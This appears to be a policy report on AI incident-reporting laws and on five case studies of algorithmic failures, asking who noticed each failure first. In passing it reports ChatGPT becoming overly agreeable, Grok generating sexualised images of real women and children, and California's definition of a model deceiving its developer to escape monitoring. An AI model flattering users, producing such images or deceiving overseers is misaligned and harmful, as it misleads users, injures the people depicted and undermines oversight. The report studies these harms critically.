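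A developer that has the logs may still not recognise a failure in them. OpenAI had the logs when ChatGPT became too agreeable in April 2025, but Dai and colleagues note that it took users' complaints to alert the company. OpenAI also admits in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious it was.

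Developers also choose what to publish. Tamkin and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at Anthropic, say that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data even when this would serve the public. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that six explicitly described monitoring their systems' outputs, while the other five were vague. Companies may well do more than they publish. But if a developer reports no failures, outsiders cannot tell whether it found none, did not look or kept quiet. This is one reason to want a law that requires developers to report failures.

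## The case for legal duties to report

A developer can find a failure in its logs and tell nobody, and a company can receive a complaint and ignore it. Supporters of legal duties therefore care less about who notices a failure first than about who must act on it. They want the law to require companies to report failures and to make someone responsible for receiving and answering those reports. AI laws so far have done much more to require reports than to ensure that someone answers them.

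### How companies respond when they don't have to

The AI Incident Database gives a rough idea of how often companies publicly answer for incidents when no law requires it. Since 2023 its editors have tagged documents they regard as a "response", defined as a public, official statement about an incident from an organisation allegedly responsible for the system. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined a March 2025 copy of the database containing 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Only 163 reports (3.4%), from 48 incidents, had the tag, and even this overstates how often companies answered. The researchers read the tagged reports and found that 97% did not meet the database's own definition. Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had made on its own initiative.

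Some of the others described what victims or legislators had done, and some quoted a company's answer to a journalist or regulator, which often blamed a third party or the user. When Epic's sepsis model made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, for example, a spokesperson pointed out that customers could tailor the model to their practice.

The official statements also lacked detail. Microsoft published one after its chatbot Tay posted racist tweets within a day of its release. A security company published another after its robot collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. The companies said they meant to learn from the incidents, but did not say what they had learned or would do differently.

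Companies do not appear to respond more often when it is obvious who is responsible. In the database, the same organisation had built and run the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of all incidents and 29% of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes, and the responses came from people other than those responsible. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, for instance, parents organised meetings, the police investigated and the local council spoke out.

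Richards and colleagues also found tentative evidence that organisations get fuller answers than individuals. Microsoft wrote a blog post after Tay insulted the public, but opened an official investigation within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. This is little more than a hypothesis because so few incidents received a real response, but it fits the idea that companies respond to those who can make trouble for them.

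The law sometimes made a difference. In seven of the incidents that drew a response, a company's own system had harmed its users. The authorities held the company accountable in three of these, in some cases under existing trading or data laws. The response to the other four was mostly insubstantial.

These figures show that companies rarely explain a failure in public, even when it has reached the press. They do not show what share of complaints companies answer, because the database relies on news stories. If a company apologised privately to a customer and fixed the fault, the database's editors would probably never hear of it. The editors have also tagged responses inconsistently.

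### How organisations come to drop an algorithm

Explaining a failure does little good if the system keeps causing harm. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied campaigns to make organisations stop using an algorithm. They collected cases from research articles, three incident databases, web searches and conversations with experts. They chose 40 that covered a range of uses and had enough public documentation, built a timeline for each, and looked for the kinds of event that came before a decision.

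Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 algorithms in at least one of the places that used them. The researchers could include only well-documented campaigns, so 24 in 40 is not the success rate for campaigns in general. The sample would leave out, for example, the case of a tenant who complained to her landlord about a face scanner and gave up.

Most of the organisations that dropped an algorithm did so by choice, often after publicity. Oregon's Department of Human Services had spent four years piloting a tool to predict child maltreatment. It decided to stop two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about the tool. The story also prompted a US senator to ask about racial bias.

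Private conversations achieved less. When Zoom's virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin, several users tweeted about it, but the company replied only after one of the tweets went viral. It invited the user who posted it to a call with its head of diversity. The call convinced him that Zoom was serious about fixing the problem, but the public never learned what the company had promised.

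People who could not attract attention, or whose opponents would not give way, had to rely on the courts, which took years. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people received through Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. One of them wrote to ask the state to return to human assessments, and nobody there could explain why that person's hours had fallen. The state abandoned the algorithm three years later, after a court ruled against it. It paid $460,000 to three plaintiffs, but hundreds of others with similar cuts got nothing, and the algorithm's supplier did not have to contribute. In a similar case in Idaho, lawyers for the beneficiaries spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before the state agreed to restore people's original budgets.

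Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that organisations used to make decisions about other people. Users of consumer products knew an algorithm was involved and could post about what it did. Non-users, the people subject to organisations' decisions, often did not know, which delayed everything that followed. Pittsburgh tried out a predictive policing system for more than a year before residents learned of it from a public report. Publicity therefore works worst for non-users, who arguably have the strongest claim to some other remedy.

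Even a successful campaign seldom helps people the algorithm has already harmed. Most organisations in the study did not reconsider their past decisions. As far as the researchers could tell, employers did not look again at rejected CVs, and Oregon did not reopen closed child welfare investigations. A duty to report harm early could reduce the number of decisions that need undoing.

A legal duty to report would help only if somebody inside the organisation recognised the harm, because an executive who thinks a complaint is false will not report it as an incident. Some owners in the study dismissed the evidence when critics first showed it to them. After an activist described harmful advice from a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, an executive at the charity accused her of lying, and withdrew the accusation only when other users objected.

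### What the law requires

By mid-2026, laws in three jurisdictions required companies to report AI incidents: the European Union, California and New York. The EU's AI Act is the broadest. Its duties take effect in stages, so a rule can be law for years before any company has to follow it.

Article 73 of the Act deals with "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and policing. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it makes both providers (the Act's term for roughly what this report calls developers) and deployers report "serious incidents" to national authorities. Sidhu and colleagues set out what counts. A malfunction or other event is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

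- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The company has two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten to report a death and 15 to report anything else. It can send an incomplete report first and add its findings later. A separate rule, Article 55, covers general-purpose models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. It requires providers of these models, but not companies that deploy them, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

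The part of the definition that covers fundamental rights matters most to affected people. Under it, a hiring tool that discriminated against older applicants could count as a serious incident without injuring anyone. The definition does not cover near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's reporting template focuses narrowly on users in its question about who suffered harm, which in hiring means the manager rather than the rejected applicants.

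The Act also gives rights to people outside these companies. Article 85 lets them complain to the national regulator that enforces the Act, and Article 86 entitles them to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in certain decisions that significantly affect them. A borrower who was refused a loan could use the explanation to trace the refusal to a model, which is often the hardest step for a non-user, but she would have to suspect that a model was involved to ask for it.

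California's law, SB 53, is much narrower. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and covers only "critical safety incidents". These are:

- access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, if this leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
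- a model deceiving its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The last of these can happen without anyone being hurt, so in this respect California requires more than the EU does. A developer must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

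SB 53 as enacted also requires the Office to provide a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. But most of these incidents are hard for the public to notice. Someone outside the company could hardly know that a model had deceived its developer or that a death resulted from stolen weights, though an employee could. The failures that outsiders do notice, such as a false face match or a cut in benefits, fall outside the definition.

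New York's RAISE Act, whose reporting duty starts in 2027, now uses California's definition of a reportable incident. An earlier version would have covered only incidents connected with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

| Rule | Who must report | What counts | Must anyone publish the reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights | No |
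| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents | No |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, as in California | No |
| OECD common reporting framework | Nobody | Harm to people, rights, infrastructure, property or the environment | No |

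The OECD framework is a template for reports that governments and others can choose to adopt. It suits affected people better than the Commission's form because it has fields for which groups suffered harm, with options such as children, businesses and trade unions, and for whether the system caused the harm directly or only contributed to it. The second field would let a report cover a case like Angela Lipps's, in which detectives' mistakes and a false match both played a part.

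Mengesha and colleagues found that as of May 2026 no other jurisdiction required or encouraged reports of AI incidents. China is a partial exception. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes a 2023 Chinese regulation that requires generative-AI services to report illegal content to the government and set up channels for users to report problems. Of all these rules, this is the closest to a duty to receive complaints from the public, but its channels are for users.

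*Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (Robusto, 2025) proposed a voluntary US national hub that would take reports from people harmed by AI as well as from developers, whistleblowers and researchers. Robusto wrote it for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and addressed it to Congress.

### Lessons from aviation and vaccines

People who want a reporting system for AI most often point to aviation. NASA runs the US Aviation Safety Reporting System for the aviation regulator but has no power over pilots or airlines. A pilot who makes or sees a mistake can report it to NASA, which removes the names and looks for hazards. With some exceptions, the regulator cannot use the report to punish the pilot, for example by suspending a licence. According to Wei and Heim, the system has received more than two million reports since it began in 1975, and these reports have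 revealed hazards that no other source had.

Aviation has mandatory reporting of serious accidents alongside many smaller schemes. The regulator alone has at least eight voluntary programmes, for groups such as flight attendants and technicians. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the regulator's records, through more than ten channels. No AI reporting system comes close to this, but these collisions are also easier to notice than many AI failures.

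American railways copied aviation's voluntary reporting system, also with NASA in charge, but it largely failed. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join, since these companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Unions also help to run some of the aviation programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions.

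Aviation is also an awkward model for affected people, because the pilot who files a report may have caused the problem and need protection from punishment before he will talk. Lipps, by contrast, needed someone to investigate the police. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn and hold it to account, because the threat of a fine discourages people from admitting mistakes. They suggest that a government that wants both may need two systems, such as a confidential one for the industry and another through which citizens' reports can lead to an audit.

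*Beyond Training* (2026) endorses Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU AI Act's reporting rules should follow aviation's by separating reports from legal liability and setting up independent investigators. Independent investigators would help affected people, who cannot inspect a system themselves. Separating reports from liability would probably encourage companies to report more, but if a court could not use those reports, a person suing over a wrongful arrest might lose her best evidence.

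Vaccine reporting is closer to what affected people need. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, run by two federal health agencies, accepts reports from patients and their families as well as doctors, and its data is open to researchers. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ten other reporting systems and found that all 11 gave the public some access to their data, even if only in summaries. The AI laws in the EU, California and New York do not require disclosure of the reports, so outside researchers may have nothing to analyse.

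The main difference between reporting problems with vaccines and with AI is that a patient knows she has had a vaccine and can find out which one. She can report a fever two days later without proving that the vaccine caused it. Someone refused a loan may not know that a model scored her, so a public channel for reporting AI failures would also need a rule that people be told when a model is used to assess them, which many auditors want the law to require.

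A duty to report does not guarantee reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cites evidence that compliance was low even where reporting vaccine reactions was mandatory. It concludes that reporting systems work best for risks that the people reporting also want to reduce. An airline wants to know about faulty engines because a crash would be a disaster for the airline too, but a lender whose model wrongly rejects some good borrowers loses only a little profit and may never notice.

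Still, mandatory reports from companies can supply most of what a regulator knows. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers of medical devices file 90% of the reports in a central US database of problems with medical products, because the law requires them to. The share may be this high because people seldom complain to the government. In a European Commission poll of consumers who had reported a problem with a product, 81% had told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a public authority. If people behave the same way with AI, a borrower will complain to the bank and a job applicant to the employer. Requiring deployers to pass such complaints on could bring in reports from far more people than a government website would.

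### Whether reporting duties reduce harm

The best evidence that a reporting duty can change behaviour comes from data breaches. Every US state requires businesses to notify people when a breach exposes their personal information. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% when states also required companies to report breaches to the state attorney general. Kesari suggested that companies may have become more careful because they expected to have to report breaches.

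The details of the law mattered. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report a breach even when the thief had stolen the encryption key too. States that closed this loophole saw a 13.1% fall in complaints about breaches. Car makers have exploited vague rules in a similar way. When the US road safety regulator was unclear about which documents on defects it wanted, manufacturers sent confusing replies or denied that the defects affected safety. One later recalled its cars over the same defects the regulator had identified.

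Incident investigation and reporting have had mixed results in other fields. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) cites research showing that investigations by transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. It adds that healthcare reporting works best when a report triggers a standard corrective action. This suggests that a reporting law achieves little if the agency receiving the reports has no staff to investigate or no power to order changes.

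A duty to report could even make detection worse. Companies have to report only the failures they know about, so the duty gives them a reason not to look. Wei and Heim warn that firms that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. Auditors have described the same attitude among AI companies. The EU's law partly addresses this by also requiring providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform after release. But as Mengesha and colleagues point out, the law does not specify a method, and a weak method could miss the same harms.

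### The harms these laws leave out

Critics object that these laws leave out most of what affected people complain about. Neither a false face match like the one that led to Lipps's arrest nor the cuts to home care in Arkansas would count in California or New York, because these cases involve neither a frontier model nor a catastrophe. In the EU, similar cases might qualify as breaches of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, but someone at the company or agency would have to recognise them as such. Mengesha and colleagues argue that even the EU's definition excludes many harms that people would ordinarily call serious.

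Wei and Heim found that most older reporting systems also do not accept reports of both safety problems and rights violations. They suggest that this is partly because, in the past, people rather than machines usually violated rights. An engineer designing a form for reporting engine failures, for example, has no reason to include a box for discrimination.

Defenders of narrow laws reply that a reporting system has to start small. Gailmard and colleagues recommend at first requiring companies to report only a tightly defined set of severe events, while letting anyone report lesser harms voluntarily. A broad duty could overwhelm a small agency with trivial reports, and vague criteria would produce data that couldn't be compared. Once the agency has experience, it can widen the definition. California legislators have widened the state's data breach law in this way, amending it several times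 to cover new kinds of sensitive information, such as biometric data.

Bommasani and colleagues make much the same recommendation, but this is weak corroboration because Gailmard, Spence and Ho worked on both reports. Bommasani and colleagues add that regulators can often deal with a harm under existing law once they learn of it. One case that Johnson and colleagues studied offers some evidence for this. It ended when the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, which did not require an AI law.

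Starting small is sensible for an agency with few staff, and Gailmard and colleagues say that their focus on severe events does not make existing problems such as bias less important. But severity is a poor guide to which harms most need a legal duty to report. A catastrophe is hard to hide and likely to attract investigators even without a reporting law, whereas a biased credit model can run for years without anyone outside the bank finding out. Catastrophes are also rare, so a law limited to them would give regulators few cases to learn from.

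The reply also depends on the voluntary half of the scheme, which most affected people would have to use and which is still mostly a proposal. California's public channel takes only critical safety incidents, and no US law gives someone like Lipps both a place to report an ordinary AI failure and a right to an answer. People in her position have to rely on journalists and lawyers instead.

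## Who noticed first in documented cases

Getting a failure corrected through journalists and lawyers can take a very long time. Dutch parents first complained about wrongful demands to repay childcare benefits many years before their government admitted the problem. When the chatbot Grok altered photos of women to undress them, the company took about three weeks to block such requests. In both cases the victims saw the harm almost at once, so the difference in delay must come from what happened after they noticed.

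The public record for these two cases and three others is detailed enough to give approximate dates for four events: the first known harm, the first complaint, the demonstration of a pattern, and the operator's admission.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare allowance. For years, if it found an error such as a missing signature, it reclaimed the whole year's allowance, which the parents had already spent. It also decided that many of these parents had acted maliciously or with gross negligence, and refused them affordable repayment plans. According to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families.

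A machine-learning model was only partly responsible for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. It learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, used several dozen indicators, and picked out suspicious applications for staff to check. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality had been discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018. But in the CAF 11 case, which exposed the scandal, officials had stopped the allowances of a whole group of families because they suspected their childminding agency of fraud. These parents knew immediately that their money had stopped, whereas a parent selected by the model would have received a request for more documents and had no way of telling that her nationality had counted against her.

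*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, gives the fullest account of who knew what. Parents' difficulties had reached parliament by November 2010, when it passed a motion asking the government to recover money from fraudulent childminding agencies rather than from the parents who had trusted them. Ministers replied two months later that parents could sue the agency, but the agency at the centre of the debate had gone bankrupt six months earlier.

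In December 2013 and June 2014, parents and people acting for them wrote to Lodewijk Asscher, the minister responsible for childcare policy. The tax office wanted each of the parents to repay sums ranging from about €8,000 to more than €30,000. Asscher replied sympathetically but said he could not intervene in individual cases. He told the inquiry in 2020 that these families had been "the tip of the iceberg".

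By then, officials had raised similar concerns. In October 2012 the head of the tax office told the junior finance minister that the sums were close to a normal annual salary. In August 2013 Asscher's own officials called full repayment a very harsh penalty for people who had not known the rules. The tax office proposed in late 2014 reclaiming only the share of the fees that parents had failed to pay themselves. Officials at Asscher's ministry rejected the idea, and he told the inquiry that he never saw it. The country's highest administrative court had upheld full repayment in 2012, which made it easy to treat the matter as closed.

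Complaints that reached the top of government were disbelieved. Eric Wiebes, who became junior finance minister in 2014, began to have doubts about one group of cases after hearing from members of parliament, outside organisations and the media. He called a meeting with the staff handling them, where he heard what he later described as "an appalling stream of vitriol" about the parents. He left convinced that the parents were malicious.

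The lawyer Eva González Pérez did the most to connect the cases. "It all started with Eva", the journalist Jan Kleinnijenhuis says in the Belasting & Douane Museum's *The exhibition texts in English*. She became involved in 2014 and won her first case the following year, according to Utrecht University's *The career of ... Eva González Pérez*. She took the problem to the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, and he referred her to the tax office's complaints department. She got nowhere there, and when she went back to him in March 2016, he referred her to the same department. He opened an investigation that November, and his report in August 2017 found that the tax office had treated 232 families with disproportionate harshness.

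The best-known insider warning in the case came in March 2017, five months before the Ombudsman's report. An official named Palmen, who had recently become technical coordinator of the benefits department, wrote to her managers that the department had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the families. The managers met the next day and discussed who would deal with the memo, but not its contents. Nobody passed it on to Wiebes. People outside the department also contributed a good deal to her warning. Managers had asked her to look into the affair just after the Ombudsman announced his investigation, and she had noticed from the file that the lawyer kept asking the same questions without getting full or correct answers.

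Even after the Ombudsman's report, ministers regarded CAF 11 as an isolated case. Wiebes's successor, Menno Snel, did not ask whether the problem was wider. He and the head of the tax office realised only in June 2019 that they had wrongly viewed the CAF 11 parents as potential fraudsters. An official advisory committee found "institutional bias" that November, almost six years after the first letters to Asscher and nine years after the motion in parliament.

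### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, involved no machine learning. The software compared what people had told the welfare agency they earned each fortnight with what their employers had told the tax office they earned over a longer period, often a whole year. If the totals differed and the person did not explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly. For a full year, this meant

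assumed fortnightly income = annual income ÷ 26

Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no earnings. The software spread her annual income of A$13,000 evenly across the year, at A$500 a fortnight. It then counted A$500 as undeclared income in each fortnight she was on benefits, and calculated a debt. To disprove the debt, she needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although the agency had told people on its website to keep them for only six months.

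Insiders identified this flaw before the scheme had harmed anyone. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. The overview by the royal commission into Robodebt, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes this advice. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, went ahead anyway and began raising debts in pilots in 2015. Ministers had told the public that a package of measures would save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

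Staff who handled the cases also objected. In early 2016, compliance officer Colleen Taylor wrote that she and her colleagues were being asked "to ignore evidence that no debt exists", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. She raised this with her supervisor and an internal help desk, but the scheme expanded.

In September 2016 the department started sending 20,000 notices a week, having previously reviewed about 20,000 cases a year by hand. Complaints about social security to the Commonwealth Ombudsman almost doubled between October and December, and a former senior official there said this rise triggered an investigation, according to InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023). These reports from non-users together signalled a problem, even though many of those complaining could not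 have explained how the software worked. The debt notices did not explain it, and some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector.

Others outside the government worked out the cause within weeks. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, told the minister in a letter that averaging was producing false debts. By January, newspapers had published many examples. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at that point.

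The Ombudsman's investigation helped to keep the scheme going. His April 2017 report criticised how the scheme operated but accepted that it produced accurate debts from the information available. For the next two years, ministers cited the report to answer critics. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, an official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. It also found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials preparing the 2015 cabinet proposal. The Commission did not refer either of them for prosecution, because their most important admissions could not be used in a criminal court.

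People who challenged their debts at a tribunal often won. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 431 cases the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt based on averaging was accurate, while in 114 it accepted averaging. People who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't, so these figures are not an error rate for the scheme. But the department had lost the argument over averaging hundreds of times. It corrected the individual debts as the tribunal directed and otherwise carried on as before. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so one person's win did little to help others who appealed.

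Victims set up a campaign called Not My Debt, where they could publish their stories anonymously and find help. According to Scientific American's *The Harm That Data Do*, the department had given one critic's private details to the press, which made others reluctant to go public and made it harder for lawyers to find someone willing to bring a test case.

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton, represented by Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. But the case led the department to seek advice from the government's Solicitor-General, who concluded in September that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. On 19 November 2019, as a second case was about to settle, the government announced that it would stop raising debts on that basis, about five years after the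 first legal warning and about three years after the surge in complaints. It later agreed to repay A$746 million to about 381,000 people.

### Wrongful arrests after face matches

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Michigan's state police had run a face search on a blurry image from the shop's security video, and it had returned his driving licence photo. A security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft in person then picked him out of a set of photos. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody.

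Like Angela Lipps, he knew immediately that the police had the wrong man, but he learned much more quickly than she did that a machine was involved. During questioning, he held the image next to his own face, and a detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. Without that remark, he might have blamed the arrest on an unreliable witness.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint for Robert Williams in June 2020, and the *New York Times* reported his case the same day. The county prosecutor apologised. Within days, Detroit's police chief said that the software, if used on its own, would misidentify people about 95% of the time. Binding rules came only in June 2024, when a lawsuit was settled. Under the settlement, Detroit's police may not arrest someone based on a face match alone, or put a person in a photo line-up only because the software returned their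 picture. They also agreed to review the cases since 2017 in which they had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The rule on line-ups addresses the mistake in Williams's case. A face search looks for people who resemble the suspect, so a witness shown the result is quite likely to pick the same wrong person. The witness's choice then seems to confirm the search result but is not independent of it.

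Williams was the first person in the United States to make such an arrest public, but police had already arrested Nijeer Parks in New Jersey in early 2019 and Michael Oliver in Detroit that summer. Both men had protested their innocence from the start, but the public learned about the face matches in their cases only after Williams came forward. A timeline built from news reports would date the first known harm a year too late if it started with Williams.

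Showing a pattern took even longer, and mostly lawyers and journalists found the other cases on Yu and Wessler's list of fourteen. An admission in one case also did not protect the next person. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match. Detroit's new rules did not bind police elsewhere, and marshals arrested Lipps on Fargo's warrant a year after the settlement.

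### Waymo cars and school buses in Austin

From the start of the school year in August 2025, cameras on the Austin school district's buses recorded driverless taxis operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, going past stopped buses. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, and the district uses the cameras to catch drivers who don't.

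In November 2025, the school district sent Waymo a list of 19 incidents in which its cars had passed stopped school buses. In one, a car passed moments after a pupil crossed in front of the bus, while the pupil was still in the road. Waymo had already updated its software, but the district's cameras recorded more cars passing buses after the update. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children, and Waymo declined. In early December, the company announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles, which meant changing their software. Further incidents followed, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation.

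Less than four months passed between the first recorded incident and the recall. Nobody had been hurt, and a child who crossed safely had no reason to complain, so a channel that relied on individual reports might have received very little. The district instead had video of each incident, with a date and a place, from a system that recorded every illegal pass, whether or not anyone was upset by it. It could also check whether Waymo's remedy had worked, which almost no affected person can do.

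The district was not the first to spot the fault. The federal road safety regulator had opened an investigation in October, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus in September. Waymo could have found every one of these incidents using its cars' own cameras, but the public record does not show whether it had counted them before the district did. The district added a series of cases from one city, which made it very difficult to argue that the Atlanta video showed an isolated event.

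### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered they could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok, the chatbot built into the site, to put her in a bikini or something more revealing. Grok posted the altered picture in the same public thread. Some of the pictures were of children. The people in the photos had often never used Grok.

Of the five cases, this was the easiest for a victim to detect. Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo of herself in a red dress on New Year's Eve and the next day found users asking Grok to undress her. She could see the request, the name of the system and the resulting picture. When she complained, other users responded by asking for more explicit pictures.

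Journalists were reporting a flood of such images by the first days of January. X at first blamed users, saying it would punish those who made illegal content. Regulators in several countries demanded answers, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On 9 January, X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images in replies, and on 14 January it said it had blocked everyone from using Grok on X to edit photos of real people into revealing clothing. Reporters still got sexualised images from Grok afterwards.

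Outsiders could estimate how common the problem was because Grok had posted its output publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised ones in 11 days. The figure includes all sexualised images, not only those made without consent, so it overstates the number of violations.

Journalists had already reported in May 2025 that Grok would produce pictures of a woman in underwear when users asked it to remove her clothes. In August, consumer groups asked American regulators to investigate a "spicy" setting in Grok's video generator. The delay was about eight months if counted from May, rather than three weeks.

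### Why some cases moved faster

| Case | First known harm | First known complaint | Who joined the cases together | Operator's admission or remedy | Time from complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | By 2010 | Raised in parliament November 2010; letters from December 2013 | A lawyer, then the Ombudsman (August 2017) | June to November 2019 | Six to nine years |
| Robodebt | 2015 pilots | Surge from October 2016 | Welfare charities and the press (December 2016) | November 2019 | Three years |
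| Face matches | Early 2019 | June 2020 (first to become public) | The ACLU and journalists, from 2020 | Detroit: apology June 2020, new rules June 2024 | Days for the apology, four years for the rules |
| Waymo in Austin | August 2025 | By November 2025 | The school district | Recall in December 2025 | Weeks |
| Grok images | Late December 2025 (similar reports in May) | Within days | Journalists and campaigners (January 2026) | Block on 14 January 2026 | About three weeks |

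In four of the five cases, the harm was obvious to the people who suffered it, such as a parent facing a €30,000 demand from the tax office or an innocent man handcuffed by police. The exception is Austin, where most of the children probably noticed nothing and cameras detected the problem. Delay therefore had little to do with whether victims could notice the harm.

Knowing that a machine was involved mattered more, but it was essential mainly in the face-match cases, where an arrest looks the same whether the mistake began with software or with a witness. Passengers and pedestrians can see that a Waymo car has no driver, and Grok's posts appeared under its own name. Robodebt's victims soon guessed that a computer was responsible, as the scheme's nickname suggests, but they still waited three years. The Dutch parents did not need to know about the risk model to show that the tax office had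 treated them unlawfully.

The cases differ most clearly in who held the evidence. In Austin and on X, outsiders had videos and pictures that anyone could understand and the operator could not plausibly dispute. In the two welfare cases, the government held the files and decided what counted as proof. To show that a debt was false, people often needed documents they no longer had, and they had to convince officials who already suspected them of cheating.

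Publicity also helped, as it did in many of the campaigns that Johnson and colleagues studied. But cost is another possible explanation, and five cases are too few to separate the two. Waymo could send new software to its cars in days, while Australia's government had to give up savings it had already budgeted for and eventually repay hundreds of millions of dollars.

### What intermediaries added

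Each of the five cases depended on someone who knew of more than one victim. González Pérez represented several families, so she could tell that the tax office was giving all of them the same inadequate answers. Welfare charities heard from people all over Australia. The ACLU could link what happened to a man in Detroit with what happened to a man in New Jersey, and like the other intermediaries, it did not need access to the software.

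Organisations that spoke for victims also took on risks that victims could not. A parent who already owed the tax office thousands of euros could hardly pay for years of litigation. After the Australian department released a critic's details, anyone who complained publicly had to consider whether it would release theirs too. When an organisation speaks for many people, it is harder to single one of them out.

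Some intermediaries made matters worse. The Dutch Ombudsman twice sent a lawyer back to the office she was complaining about, and the Dutch courts upheld full repayment until October 2019. The Australian Ombudsman noticed the surge in complaints, but his report then gave the scheme an official defence. An intermediary that depends on the operator for its information can make the operator's account more credible. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a legal duty for departments and their staff to help the Ombudsman with investigations. It also recommended publishing important first-level tribunal decisions, which would have let later claimants and their lawyers see that others had already won.

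### Whether affected people were first

Documented cases only partly support the claim that affected people notice failures first. Australian government lawyers identified the flaw in Robodebt before the first debt notice went out. By 2018, two years before Williams's arrest, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* study had shown that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on white men. The search result that led to Williams carried a printed warning from Michigan's state police that it was not a positive identification or grounds for arrest.

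These early warnings were mostly predictions. A lawyer could think that averaging might be unlawful without knowing how many people would receive false debts, and a study could measure error rates without identifying anyone who had been wrongly jailed. Affected people supplied proof that the predicted harm was happening. Colleen Taylor's warning was an exception, because she could see from real files that particular debts were false, months before the surge in complaints. Frontline staff like her may be best placed to detect failures, because they see many cases and know what the system is doing.

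In the Dutch case, it is hard to say who noticed first. Parents' troubles had reached parliament by 2010, while the earliest internal warning in the inquiry's account about the scale of repayments dates from 2012. But in 2009 the tax office had asked the government's lawyer whether it could reclaim the whole allowance when parents had not paid their share. He called that option arguable and suggested assessing each case on its merits, but he was advising on a policy and did not report that it had hurt anyone.

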